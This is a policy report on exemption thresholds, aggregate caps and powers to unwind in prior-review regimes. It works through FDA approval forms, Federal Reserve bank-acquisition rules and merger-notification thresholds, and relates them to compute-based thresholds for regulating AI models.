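# Exemption thresholds, aggregate caps and powers to unwind in pre-approval regimes for AI development

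## What prior review is and why regulators exempt small cases

Prior review is a legal rule under which an activity may not begin, or a product may not go on sale, until a regulator has examined it or a waiting period has passed. Governments apply it to new medicines, company mergers, bank acquisitions, polluting factories and radioactive materials, and some legislators now want to apply it to the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of these regimes have an exemption threshold, a size below which an activity does not need review. Many add an aggregate cap, which limits how much exempt activity one actor, or all actors together, may carry out in a given period. Many also keep a power to unwind, or reverse, something already done, for example by making a company sell a business it has bought.

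An exemption threshold keeps trivial filings from overwhelming the regulator. An aggregate cap prevents a firm from avoiding review by splitting a large project into pieces that each fall below the threshold. A power to unwind lets the regulator correct mistakes in what it let through.

### Licences, notifications and enforcement after the fact

Local, state and federal agencies in the United States issue millions of permits, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as permission that an agency grants, at its discretion and subject to judicial review, to do something that a statute would otherwise forbid. Permits lie between exempting an activity entirely and prohibiting it outright, and they differ mainly in their default. A "specific permit" covers one applicant, who may not proceed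 until the agency has reviewed and approved the case. A "general permit" covers a category of activity in advance, and anyone in the category may proceed unless the agency withdraws the permission.

A licence, in the ordinary sense, works like a specific permit, in that the firm needs the regulator's approval before it starts. A notification with a waiting period requires less of the regulator. The firm files its plans, waits a fixed number of days and may then start unless the regulator objects. Under after-the-fact enforcement, the firm can start without any prior review, and regulators or courts act once something has gone wrong.

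The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses all of these at once, and its consumer guide *Is It Really "FDA Approved"?* explains which products fall under each.

| Form | What the firm must do first | If the regulator does nothing | Example at the FDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence | Obtain approval | The product stays off the market | New drugs; the riskiest medical devices, such as mechanical heart valves |
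| Notification with a waiting period | File and wait | The product may go on sale | New infant formula (90 days) |
| After-the-fact enforcement | Often nothing | The product is already on sale | Most dietary supplements |

Most low-risk devices, such as tongue depressors and elastic bandages, are exempt from giving notice before sale, though general controls still apply to them.

Trials of new drugs in people show how much depends on the default when a regulator does not act in time. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a company may begin a trial thirty days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". Permission that arises because a deadline has passed is called deemed approval. Once the FDA has imposed a hold, the default is reversed. The agency has thirty days to answer a company that has addressed all the problems, but the trial may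 not proceed if the agency misses that deadline. The initial review is fairly light, but the FDA has strong powers to stop a trial later. It can put a running trial on hold, in which case the company may recruit no new patients and should take existing ones off the drug unless the agency specifically permits otherwise. In the worst cases it can terminate the trial, immediately if the danger is immediate and substantial.

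Enforcement after the fact also takes more than one form. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, separate liability, under which a firm pays if its product turns out to be harmful, from withdrawal regulation, under which an agency can order the product off the market. They compare both with authorisation, where the agency controls entry as well as exit. Sectors mix these very differently. By the figures they cite, a drug takes twelve years on average to get from preclinical testing to FDA approval, while the tests that preceded certification of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted less than two years, because aviation leans more on the threat of damages. (Two of the aircraft crashed within two years of entering service, and damages could only follow the deaths.)

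Henry and colleagues base their explanation on who receives the benefits. The maker of a valuable drug captures only part of the good it does, so it already has too little incentive to develop one, and the threat of liability weakens that incentive further. Most consumer products bring little benefit beyond what their makers capture, and liability usefully discourages firms from spending too long on doubtful products.

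### When it pays to check in advance

Prior review needs a justification, because regulators could instead act later with better information. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, model a regulator who can learn a project's effects only by letting it start. In their model, blocking a project in advance makes sense only when it would do more harm than good on average and undoing it later would be expensive.

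An example with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter. A project runs for two periods and is equally likely to bring society a gain of 10 in both periods or a loss of 14 in both. It loses 2 per period on average, so a regulator who could never reverse it should block it. If the regulator can instead see the first period's result and then stop the project at a cost of 1, the first period still loses 2 on average, but the second brings an even chance of gaining 10 or paying 1 to stop, which is worth 4.5. The total is a gain of 2.5, so the regulator should let the project start. If stopping costs more than 6, the total is negative and the regulator should block the project.

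This is the basic argument for a power to unwind, but the power has limits. A firm that expects to bear the cost of reversal may abandon a project that would be good on average for everyone, and Ottaviani and Wickelgren find cases where the regulator does better by committing in advance not to reopen the matter. Firms can also raise the cost of reversal on purpose. The article cites Facebook's integration of its platform with WhatsApp's, which would make a break-up costlier.

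### The cost test for an exemption

Review costs something even when the answer is yes. The regulator spends staff time, the firm spends money on the filing, and a harmless activity starts late. For a class of similar cases, let *p* be the chance that a case causes harm, *H* the size of that harm, *r* the chance that review would prevent it, and *c* the cost of review and delay per case. The regulator should exempt the class when

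*p* × *H* × *r* < *c*

In an invented example of the test, a regulator receives 1,000 small applications a year. One in 1,000 would cause $2 million of harm, and review would catch half of the harmful cases. Reviewing one application therefore prevents 0.001 × $2 million × 0.5 = $1,000 of harm on average. If review and delay cost $20,000 per case, reviewing all 1,000 costs $20 million a year and prevents $1 million of harm, so the regulator should exempt them. Reviewing an application with the same odds but a potential harm of $200 million prevents $100,000 of harm on average, which exceeds the cost of review. Review breaks even when the potential harm is *H* = *c* / (*p* × *r*), which here is $20,000 / (0.001 × 0.5) = $40 million.

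If anything, the sum understates the case for an exemption. Reviewers have limited time, and reading a thousand trivial files leaves less of it for the few that matter, which lowers *r* for those files too.

Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?*, a 2004 article on exemptions for small firms and small transactions, puts size directly into the formula. The cost of regulation has a fixed part, *F*, and a part that grows with size, *a* × *S*. The benefit is *b* × *S*. Costs exceed benefits, and an exemption makes sense, when

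*S* < *F* / (*b* − *a*)

In the invented example, *S* is the potential harm in dollars, *F* is $20,000, *b* is *p* × *r* = 0.0005 and *a* is zero, so the threshold is again $40 million. If review also cost one dollar for every $10,000 of potential harm, the threshold would rise to $50 million.

This result depends on compliance having a fixed cost, and there is decent evidence that it does. Bradford cites an estimate by Crain and Hopkins that US firms with fewer than twenty employees spent $6,975 per employee on complying with federal rules in 2000, 60% more than larger firms. Such figures deserve some suspicion, because many come from surveys and the firms that answer have a reason to exaggerate. A 1986 study by Brock and Evans found no substantial economies of scale in pollution control, but small firms were often already exempt from those rules, formally or informally, which would hide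 a fixed cost. On balance, the studies support a fixed cost for many kinds of regulation, though its size varies a lot.

Exemptions also create burdens. The regulator must enforce the threshold, firms must work out which side of it they are on, and some will waste effort getting under it. Bradford includes these burdens in the calculation and finds that they justify a lower threshold, in some cases zero.

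### When harm does not follow size

The test assumes that harm grows with whatever the regulator measures, though the relationship need not be linear. Some scholars think small firms cause more than their share of harm and others think large firms do, and Bradford shows that a threshold can be justified on either view. The argument requires the benefit of regulation to fall to zero as size does, while some fixed cost remains.

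That can fail when the regulator measures the wrong thing. For example, a threshold set in kilograms would exempt a vial of smallpox. Bradford advises measuring the quantity that the benefits of regulation increase with, such as tonnes of pollutant for a pollution rule, and falling back on a proxy such as sales only if it tracks that quantity closely. A proxy can also become less accurate if firms find ways to do more harm per unit of what it measures.

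The assumption can also fail because the threshold changes behaviour. In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, Kaplow (2017) argues that small firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm because they are exempt and because harmful activity moves to them. He cites work by Becker and Henderson on air pollution in the United States, where production shifted to new small plants that inspectors rarely visited. In his model, some firms cut their output to just below the threshold to qualify for the exemption. An unusual cluster of cases just below a threshold is called bunching, and regulators usually treat it as a sign of avoidance.

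Bunching may not always be bad. A firm that shrinks to escape regulation does more harm per unit of output, but it also produces fewer units. Kaplow finds that the incentive to shrink can be too weak as well as too strong. He also finds that it may be best to have no exemption, however high the cost of compliance, because that cost discourages output that is harmful anyway. Bradford, by contrast, concludes that some threshold is nearly always efficient, leaving aside the costs of running an exemption. They differ mainly over whether firms adjust their output. The simple test is a fair guide where firms cannot easily do so, but a regulator who relies on it where they can will probably exempt too much.

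Harms can also be minor in each case but serious in total when many people contribute to them, as a commentary in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes in discussing Biber and Ruhl's work. Biber and Ruhl recommend general permits only where the risk is low both case by case and cumulatively, and where cases differ little. They recommend specific permits for high-risk activities that vary widely. Dietary supplements give some idea of how far numbers can grow in a lightly controlled market. The number of products has increased nearly twentyfold since 1994, according to the FDA's *Information for Consumers on Using Dietary Supplements*.

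Deliberate splitting is a version of the same problem. In the invented example above, a firm could divide its $200 million project into a hundred pieces of $2 million. Reviewing any one piece would prevent only $1,000 of expected harm, so each falls below the threshold. Together, the pieces still carry $100,000 of preventable harm, and a single review of the whole project would have cost $20,000. An aggregation rule adds separate transactions together before comparing them with the threshold, so the project is reviewed as if it had not been split. An aggregate cap has a similar but cruder effect, because it limits the total whether or not the pieces belong to a single plan.

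A plain exemption leaves the regulator no remedy for the occasional small case that is dangerous. Biber and Ruhl call exemptions "safe harbors" because the agency cannot bring a particular project back under regulation once it qualifies. A general permit keeps that option open, as does a call-in power, which lets a regulator review a case below the threshold.

### The units for AI

AI has no obvious equivalent of a bank's assets or a factory's emissions, and lawmakers have most often used training compute as the measure. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In a training run, computers process examples and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve the model's outputs. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, used to train a model. For language models, a common estimate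 is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would finish that training in about 17 days. Developers can train one model in several runs, so a law that sets a limit in FLOP also has to specify which runs to add together.

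Compute is a proxy in Bradford's sense, since any harm comes from what the finished model does and how people use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds in general as often imperfect but necessary, and says policymakers should be able to replace the metric as well as update the number. The European Union and California already use compute thresholds in their AI laws to decide which models or developers to cover.

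Neither of those lines is a licence requirement. As of December 2026, the United States has no statutory licence for AI models either, although bills in Congress propose one (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). The government has restricted releases by other means, including export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

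## Bank acquisitions: a threshold, a twelve-month cap and a power to reverse in one scheme

US law subjects bank holding companies, which are companies that control one or more banks, to an exemption threshold, an aggregate cap and a power to unwind. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a bank holding company needs permission from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, before it buys another bank, and it may own other kinds of business only within limits. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors writes the rules and decides the hard cases, while the twelve regional Reserve Banks decide most of the others.

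### A faster route for well-run companies

The Federal Reserve's *Bank Holding Companies and Change in Bank Control (Regulation Y)* (1997) revised Regulation Y, the Board's main rule on bank holding companies, to introduce an expedited review for bank acquisitions by well-run companies. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Common Questions and Answers on Regulation Y*, the aim was to reduce burden and delay for companies that meet "objective and verifiable standards".

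A company that qualifies for the faster route sends its Reserve Bank a short notice instead of a full application, but it still has to wait for approval before making the acquisition.

The eCFR's *Expedited action for certain bank acquisitions by well-run bank holding companies*, in the text current on 16 June 2026, lists the conditions, some of which are financial. The holding company and its lead bank must be "well capitalised" before and immediately after the deal, meaning their capital (roughly, the owners' money available to absorb losses) is comfortably above the legal minimum. Banks that together hold at least 80% of the group's bank assets must also be well capitalised, and none of the group's banks may be undercapitalised.

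Other conditions concern conduct. "Well managed" status depends on bank examiners' ratings, and no bank in the group may have one of the two lowest overall ratings. A company that has just bought a weak bank can leave it out of this last test for a year if there is an acceptable recovery plan and such banks make up less than 10% of the group's bank assets. The group also needs a satisfactory record of lending in its communities and must not have been under a formal enforcement order in the past twelve months.

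The deal must not leave the company with more than 35% of deposits in any local market. It also must not raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, by more than 200 points in a market where the index ends up at 1,800 or higher. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market.

Then come the size limits, which use risk-weighted assets. A bank multiplies each asset by a weight that reflects its risk. Cash has a weight of zero, a typical home mortgage 50% and a typical business loan 100%, so a bank with $100 million of each has $150 million of risk-weighted assets. A single deal may bring in no more than $7.5 billion of them. The twelve-month cap is

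*A* + *Q* ≤ 0.35 × *R*

where *A* is the risk-weighted assets in the proposed deal, *Q* is the amount acquired in other deals that the Federal Reserve approved by an expedited route in the twelve months before the filing, and *R* is the acquirer's own risk-weighted assets.

The percentage limit mainly restricts smaller companies, and the $7.5 billion limit mainly restricts larger ones. For a company with less than about $21.4 billion of risk-weighted assets, 35% of its own size is less than $7.5 billion, so the percentage is the stricter limit even for a single deal. The percentage hardly restricts very large companies. On size alone, a company with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets could buy 46 banks of $7.5 billion each in a year without exceeding the cap, although the competition tests would probably stop it sooner.

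The percentage cap does not apply to companies with less than $300 million of risk-weighted assets after the deal. Some community banks use a simpler capital rule and do not calculate risk-weighted assets. For holding companies under that rule, the Board applies the same 35% and $7.5 billion limits to total assets instead.

The Board or the Reserve Bank has five business days after the public comment period closes to approve the deal or require a full application, and the Board can extend this by up to five more. Neither may approve the deal before the third business day, except in an emergency. The regulator that supervises the target bank has thirty calendar days to give its views, and if it recommends disapproval in writing, the Board must revoke any approval already given.

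The Board can also require a full application from a company that passes every other test, if it wants to look more closely at any factor the law requires it to consider. A single timely and substantive objection from a member of the public also takes the deal off the expedited route.

### Four acquisitions in one year

In this invented example, a well-run holding company with $20 billion of risk-weighted assets wants to buy four banks in one year. It passes all the other tests and completes each purchase before filing for the next.

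| Month | Target's assets | Acquirer's assets before the deal | Twelve-month total | Total as share of acquirer | Route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | 3.0 | 20.0 | 3.0 | 15.0% | Expedited |
| May | 2.0 | 23.0 | 5.0 | 21.7% | Expedited |
| August | 1.5 | 25.0 | 6.5 | 26.0% | Expedited |
| November | 3.5 | 26.5 | 10.0 | 37.7% | Full application |

All four targets are well below the $7.5 billion limit, and the first three deals also fit under the cap. The fourth target is slightly larger than the first, but it would bring the total to $10 billion, which is over the cap of about $9.3 billion (35% of $26.5 billion). In November, the company could buy at most about $2.8 billion by the expedited route.

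The company can file a full application for the fourth bank. If it has already sent a short notice by mistake, it loses little time, because the Federal Reserve treats the application as accepted on the day the notice arrived. The company can instead wait until the following March, when the February approval will be more than twelve months old and no longer count. The same purchase would then bring the total to only $7 billion.

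The cap therefore limits how fast a company can grow through lightly reviewed purchases, but not its overall growth. Purchases approved through a full application do not count towards the total, and they enlarge the base on which the cap is calculated. If the Board approves the fourth deal, the company will have $30 billion of risk-weighted assets and a cap of $10.5 billion, of which it will have used only $6.5 billion.

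A growing base has another effect. One purchase cannot exceed 35% of the acquirer's starting size. With a long series of very small purchases, the total *T* has to satisfy *T* ≤ 0.35 × (*R* + *T*), where *R* is the starting size, and this allows *T* to reach about 54% of *R*. Splitting can therefore buy some extra room even under a rule that adds the pieces together. This assumes that the base includes the banks already bought, as the word "consolidated" in the regulation suggests. (In the example, measuring against the original $20 billion would give the same result for all four deals.)

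### Businesses other than banks

The U.S. Code's *Interests in nonbanking organizations* generally bans bank holding companies from owning companies that are not banks. The requirements a company must meet vary by exception, and a stake of 5% or less in another company generally needs no approval.

Well-run companies can use a second expedited procedure for activities that the Board already permits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the Board or the Reserve Bank has twelve business days to act on the proposal or move it to the slower procedure. The Federal Reserve's *Bank Holding Company*, a filing guide, says that these proposals need no publication, unlike proposals to acquire banks. Assets acquired this way count towards the same twelve-month cap as bank purchases, so a company gains no extra allowance by alternating between the two procedures.

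Some activities and purchases require only notice afterwards. A company in good standing can start a permitted activity from scratch and tell its Reserve Bank within ten business days. A lending company can buy loan assets from another lender without prior approval if its purchases in any twelve months do not exceed $100 million or half of its own risk-weighted assets, whichever is less. It may buy no more than half of the seller's lending business, and it must notify the Reserve Bank within thirty days of the purchase. The Board can withdraw this exemption from a particular company by notifying it in advance. This small provision is closer to a pure exemption with a cap than the expedited procedure for banks is.

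Financial holding companies have much more freedom. A bank holding company can gain this status, which lets it own securities firms and insurers, if all its banks are well capitalised and well managed. The eCFR's *Financial Holding Companies* requires the banks to remain so. The company can then generally buy a financial firm and notify the Board within thirty days afterwards.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limited that freedom by requiring a financial holding company to get prior approval for any such deal in which it would acquire more than $10 billion of total assets. The threshold applies to each transaction separately, with no twelve-month cap, so two unrelated purchases of $9 billion each would both be exempt from this requirement. This seems to be a gap compared with the procedure for bank purchases, though the Act has a separate section on concentration among large financial firms.

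### Small investments abroad

Regulation K, which covers American banks' foreign business, contains something close to what Biber and Ruhl call a general permit. The Federal Reserve Board gives "general consent" in advance to small foreign investments, so an eligible investor can make them without asking. The Federal Reserve (2001) revised these procedures along with the rest of the regulation.

The limits depend on the investor's type and condition, and most are percentages of tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' equity. The following figures come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investment procedures* (2011).

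| Limit as a share of tier 1 capital | Holding company, well run | Member bank, well run | Holding company, other | Member bank, other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One subsidiary | 10% | 2% | 5%, or $25 million if less | 1%, or $25 million if less |
| One joint venture | 5% | 1% | 5%, or $25 million if less | 1%, or $25 million if less |
| Total over twelve months | 20% | 10% | 10% | 5% |

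A member bank is one that belongs to the Federal Reserve System. The limits on a single subsidiary or joint venture apply to the amount invested "in one transaction or a series of transactions", so a bank cannot avoid them by paying in instalments.

A well-run holding company with $2 billion of tier 1 capital could therefore invest $200 million in one foreign subsidiary and $400 million in all its foreign investments over twelve months. Two $200 million investments would reach the twelve-month cap. A third within the twelve months would require thirty days' notice to the Board, which can suspend the notice period or require its specific consent. If the company stopped being well run, its limit for one subsidiary would fall from $200 million to $25 million.

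General consent does not cover some unfamiliar ventures, however small. An investor needs the Board's specific consent for its first foreign subsidiary or joint venture, unless an affiliate has already received approval for one. A member bank also cannot use general consent to make a foreign bank its affiliate in a country where the group has no banking presence.

The Board may modify or suspend these procedures at any time, after giving notice, for one investor or for a whole type of business. A suspension stops future investments but does not undo existing ones. However, the Board can require an investor to end an existing activity, without first proving harm, if the investor cannot supply the information needed to check that it is obeying US banking law. The eCFR's *Procedures for filing and processing notices*, as current in 2026, gives the Board the same power to suspend general consent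 for investments in export trading companies.

### Orders to stop or sell

Notice after the fact is of little use unless the Board can act on it. The U.S. Code allows it to intervene when it has reasonable cause to believe that an activity, or the ownership of a nonbank subsidiary, poses a serious risk to the safety, soundness or stability of one of the company's banks. The Board must also find that continuing the activity or ownership would be inconsistent with sound banking principles or with the purposes of the banking statutes.

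The Board first gives the company notice and a chance for a hearing, and consults the bank's main supervisor. It can then order the company to end the activity or give up the subsidiary, normally within 120 days. The company may choose to give up the bank instead. The Board can issue the order whether it approved the business, received notice of it afterwards or never heard of it. Courts can review the order only through the Act's own appeal procedure.

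The law makes reversal easier by allowing a company to distribute the subsidiary's shares to its own shareholders. The company then does not have to find a buyer within four months, and the subsidiary can keep operating under the same owners. By Ottaviani and Wickelgren's reasoning, this strengthens the case for letting such business start without prior approval.

The Board has a different power when a financial holding company's banks stop being well capitalised or well managed. It notifies the company, which then has 45 days to sign an agreement to correct the problem. Until the problem is corrected, the Board can restrict what the company and its affiliates do. If the problem remains after 180 days, the Board can require the company to sell its banks, unless the company ends the activities that only a financial holding company may carry on. The Board can extend both periods. A company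 must therefore stay eligible, or it may have to give up activities it has already begun.

Some exemptions set a deadline for disposal. A company that takes over shares or other assets from a borrower who has defaulted needs no prior approval, but it must dispose of them within two years. The Board can grant extensions up to a total of ten years.

These powers mainly cover dangerous nonbank business and companies whose banks have weakened. They do not let the Board reverse the purchase of a healthy bank merely because it regrets the approval, so for an ordinary bank merger, most of the protection still comes before the deal.

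### Why the measurements work

Banks have to report the quantities these limits use whether or not they plan to buy anything. They file quarterly balance sheets under common accounting rules, and outside auditors check the annual accounts of larger banks. Under the U.S. Code, the Board can require reports under oath and examine a holding company and its subsidiaries, and it must rely on existing reports and externally audited statements as far as possible.

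An expedited notice therefore adds little new information. For most larger acquirers, it includes a shortened balance sheet, adjusted for the deal, and the resulting capital ratios. When the target is also a bank, its supervisor has a history of its figures from before the proposed purchase, so a company would find it hard to make a $3 billion target look like a $2 billion one.

Risk-weighted assets are somewhat easier to dispute than total assets. Banks have a reason to prefer a lower figure even when they are not making an acquisition, because it reduces the capital they must hold. But regulators set most of the weights, and examiners can check how a bank applies them.

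The second advantage is that the regulator already knows the firm. "Well managed" would mean little without examiners who visit, assign ratings and follow up. The bank-style charter that some people have proposed for AI companies would need similar supervision before good standing could mean as much.

Even in banking, a company can keep its access to lighter review for too long if examiners are slow to downgrade its rating. In October 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Board's vice chair for supervision, announced a reorganisation of bank supervision. She linked it to an outside review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). She said the growing number of committees had delayed action and made it unclear who was responsible.

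### Complaints about delay, and the changes of 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent criticism has come from banks and concerns delay. In *The cost of standing still*, Carney (2025) complained on behalf of the American Bankers Association about a 14-month wait for approval of Capital One's merger with Discover and a community bank's six-month wait for permission to open a branch. The association represents the firms that would benefit from faster approval, and the Capital One deal was far too large for the expedited route.

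The Federal Reserve's *Bank Applications and M&A* reports more moderate delays. Approved merger applications took a median of 56 days and an average of 85 in 2025, down from 58 and 101 the year before. The median was 48 days for the 134 applications without adverse comments and 108 days for the 11 that received them. These figures combine expedited and full applications, and the contested deals may have been harder to review anyway. Still, they suggest that most delay falls on a minority of cases.

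The Federal Reserve denied only two of the 2,501 applications of all kinds that it dealt with from 2023 to 2025. In those years it approved 340 merger applications and companies withdrew 42, some presumably because they expected a refusal, so the low number of denials doesn't necessarily mean the review is a formality.

The Federal Reserve OIG concluded in March, in *The Board Should Enhance Its Ability to Monitor the Efficiency and Timeliness* (2026), that the Board needed to better track how long merger and acquisition applications take. In July the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to Bowman to welcome the shorter times and ask for further progress. The wording of the expedited procedure for bank purchases has not changed in response. As of June 2026, it had last been amended in December 2019.

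The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state banks, has proposed larger changes to its own merger reviews. Mondaq's *FDIC Board Proposes Two New Rules And Rescinds A 2016 Supervisory Statement* (2026) describes a new class of very small deals that would need only a short letter and would generally be deemed approved after five business days. To qualify, an acquisition would have to be below the general merger notification threshold and amount to less than 5% of the acquirer's assets. The FDIC would also raise the limit for another expedited category from 10% to 25% of the acquirer's assets. The proposal would not change the Federal Reserve's procedure. Comments closed on 23 November 2026.

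Adverse comments would also no longer automatically remove a deal from expedited review under the FDIC's proposal, according to the National Law Review's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Bank Merger Review Framework*. The proposal is stricter about buying a bank piece by piece. A bank that bought at least 80% of another institution's assets over a rolling twelve months would generally have to treat the purchases together as a merger.

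Bowman said in October that the Board would consider raising fixed-dollar asset thresholds to account for inflation and economic growth, with further adjustments every five years. The $7.5 billion limit on a single deal is also a fixed amount, but it is unclear whether the proposals will cover it. The 35% cap doesn't need adjusting because it grows with the acquirer.

Changes to the risk weights would affect both limits less visibly. In March 2026 regulators proposed basing the weight of a home loan on its size relative to the value of the house (ABA Banking Journal, *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements*, 2026). If a target's mortgages received lower weights, its risk-weighted assets would fall without any change in its loans, and a deal slightly too large for the expedited route could become small enough to qualify. The acquirer's risk-weighted assets might fall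 too, which would lower its twelve-month cap.

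## How merger regulators set the size line, and what firms do just below it

Bank regulators can measure a deal with figures that banks already report. Merger control covers nearly every industry, and in the United States it measures deals mainly by their value, which depends largely on the price the buyer and seller negotiate. This gives the two parties some influence over whether the deal falls below the exemption threshold, and several economists have tried to measure how much they use it.

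The US system dates from the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976. Before then, according to Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger*, rival firms often merged quietly and hoped that by the time the government noticed, their businesses would be too entangled to separate. In *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) mentions El Paso Natural Gas, which bought its only potential rival in one market. The government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

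The Act requires the parties to larger mergers to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice in advance, and then to wait. It did not change which mergers are illegal, so either agency can still challenge a smaller deal if it finds out about it.

### The American test

A deal needs a filing in 2026 only if the buyer would then hold more than $133.9 million of the target's shares or assets, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026). The threshold was $126.4 million in 2025.

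Deals between $133.9 million and $535.5 million must also pass a "size-of-person" test, which requires one party to have sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million (Mondaq, *2026 HSR Merger Notification Thresholds Fees Announced*, 2026). Above $535.5 million, the size of the parties no longer matters, though some types of deal are exempt on other grounds.

The second test leaves a large gap. Suppose a big software company pays $500 million for a start-up with $5 million of sales and $10 million of assets on its books. The start-up is too small to meet the size-of-person test, so the parties need not file. Accounting rules often keep patents and software that a firm developed itself off its balance sheet, so a valuable company can report few assets.

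After filing, the parties wait 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is making a cash offer directly to shareholders. They may then close the deal unless an agency has asked for more information, which extends the wait. In the terms used earlier, this is a notification with a waiting period.

The size test counts shares the buyer already owns. A buyer with $90 million of a company's shares must file before buying another $50 million worth, because it would end up with $140 million, even though neither purchase exceeds the threshold by itself. But the test only adds up holdings in the same target. A company could buy ten unrelated rivals for $100 million each without filing, and the Act has nothing like the twelve-month cap on bank acquisitions.

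### Deals designed to avoid a filing

Under Rule 801.90, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), the agencies disregard any device the parties used to avoid a filing and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. Failing to file when required could cost $41,484 a day in 2018.

To get below the size line, a target might pay its owners a special cash dividend just before the sale, which lowers the price the buyer has to pay. FTC staff once advised that such dividends could never count as avoidance, but they have withdrawn that advice. Commenting on a case against Canon and Toshiba, FTC staff also warned that restructuring a deal to postpone a filing can bring substantial penalties, even if the parties eventually file.

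The rule depends on the parties' purpose, which is hard to prove when a deal's structure also has an ordinary business reason. The rule is also weaker when the deal may not be an acquisition. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) discusses Nvidia's deal with Groq, a maker of AI chips. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and agreed to hire its key employees, and the companies apparently did not file. In March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, suggesting that the deal may have been a transaction for avoidance.

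### Turnover or price

The European Union sets its merger thresholds by turnover, or annual sales. Under its main test, a merger goes to the European Commission if the companies have combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. An alternative test uses lower figures for companies with sales in several member states.

Turnover is a fairly robust measure. Auditors have usually checked it, and last year's sales are already fixed by the time two companies start negotiating. It also shows whether a company does much business in the territory. Its weakness is that start-ups with promising products but few sales often fall below the notification threshold (Competition Policy International, 2020).

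Facebook's 2014 purchase of WhatsApp is the usual example of a large deal that did not meet the EU's turnover tests. Facebook agreed to pay about $19 billion for a company with roughly $10 million of revenue the year before. The Commission reviewed the deal only because it was notifiable in three member states and Facebook asked for a single review instead.

Germany and Austria both added tests based on the value of the transaction in 2017, at €400 million and €200 million respectively. India followed in 2024 with a threshold of 20 billion rupees, then about $240 million. All three also require the target to have significant operations in the country, since the global price doesn't measure how much of the business is there. The local requirement makes the test less precise, because a free app may have millions of local users and no local sales, and someone has to decide whether those users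 amount to significant operations.

Value tests catch expensive purchases of firms with little revenue, but the parties have more control over the price than over last year's sales. The price can also be uncertain if part of the payment depends on how the business performs later. American evidence helps show how much this matters.

### What happened when the US threshold rose

Congress raised the threshold sharply in 2001, from about $15 million to $50 million. Notifications fell by 70%. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the change to compare newly exempt mergers with larger ones that companies still had to report. He also separated "horizontal" mergers, between firms in the same industry, from the rest, because horizontal mergers are more likely to harm competition. His estimate is, in outline,

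effect = (Δ*H* − Δ*N*) for newly exempt deals − (Δ*H* − Δ*N*) for deals that were never exempt

where Δ*H* is the change in horizontal mergers after 2001 and Δ*N* is the change in other mergers. The subtraction within each bracket removes anything that affected all deals of that size, such as easier credit. Subtracting the second bracket removes anything that made horizontal mergers more popular at every size.

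The sample contains over 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and horizontal mergers among them rose sharply. Wollmann (2018), in the online appendix to *Stealth Consolidation*, estimates the increase at 324 a year. The results barely changed when he left out software companies, or all deals above $150 million. He thinks the exemption removed a deterrent, so rivals that would not have tried to merge under scrutiny went ahead once they no longer had to report.

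Stapp accepts that the threshold affected merger activity but not that the extra mergers were harmful. Wollmann defined industries by four-digit codes, which often cover much more than a real market. In 52 of 80 cartel cases that Werden and Froeb examined, the coded industry was at least 100 times the apparent size of the market. The data also cannot be used to separate mergers that raise prices from those that cut costs. Blocked mergers fell from 13 a year to 9, but these numbers are too small to tell whether enforcement changed.

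These are fair limits on what the study shows about harm, but they weaken the finding about behaviour less. Codes that are too wide put some mergers between non-competitors into the horizontal group, which should make the two groups look more alike and wouldn't easily create a sudden gap in 2001.

Wollmann's later study examines harm in one industry, kidney dialysis in the United States. Patients need treatment several times a week and go to a clinic nearby, so a local market may consist of two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each. About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and the parties had to report only around half of these changes. The FTC required companies to sell clinics in almost 90% of the reported purchases that would have made a local market highly concentrated. It did so in almost none of the exempt purchases with the same effect, even where the buyer gained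 a monopoly.

Wollmann finds that quality declined after exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration. Patient survival fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and hospitalisation rose by 4 points from 64%. This is much stronger evidence than a count of mergers, although it comes from an industry where the government sets most prices and firms compete mainly on quality.

In *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, Aggarwal and Baxamusa studied unreported purchases of public companies, whose market prices make the deal value hard to manipulate. These purchases led to less research spending and patenting than reported mergers did, both by the buyers and by their competitors. Several other countries also relaxed their notification rules, and many of them show signs of the same consolidation, according to ProMarket's *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation* (2023).

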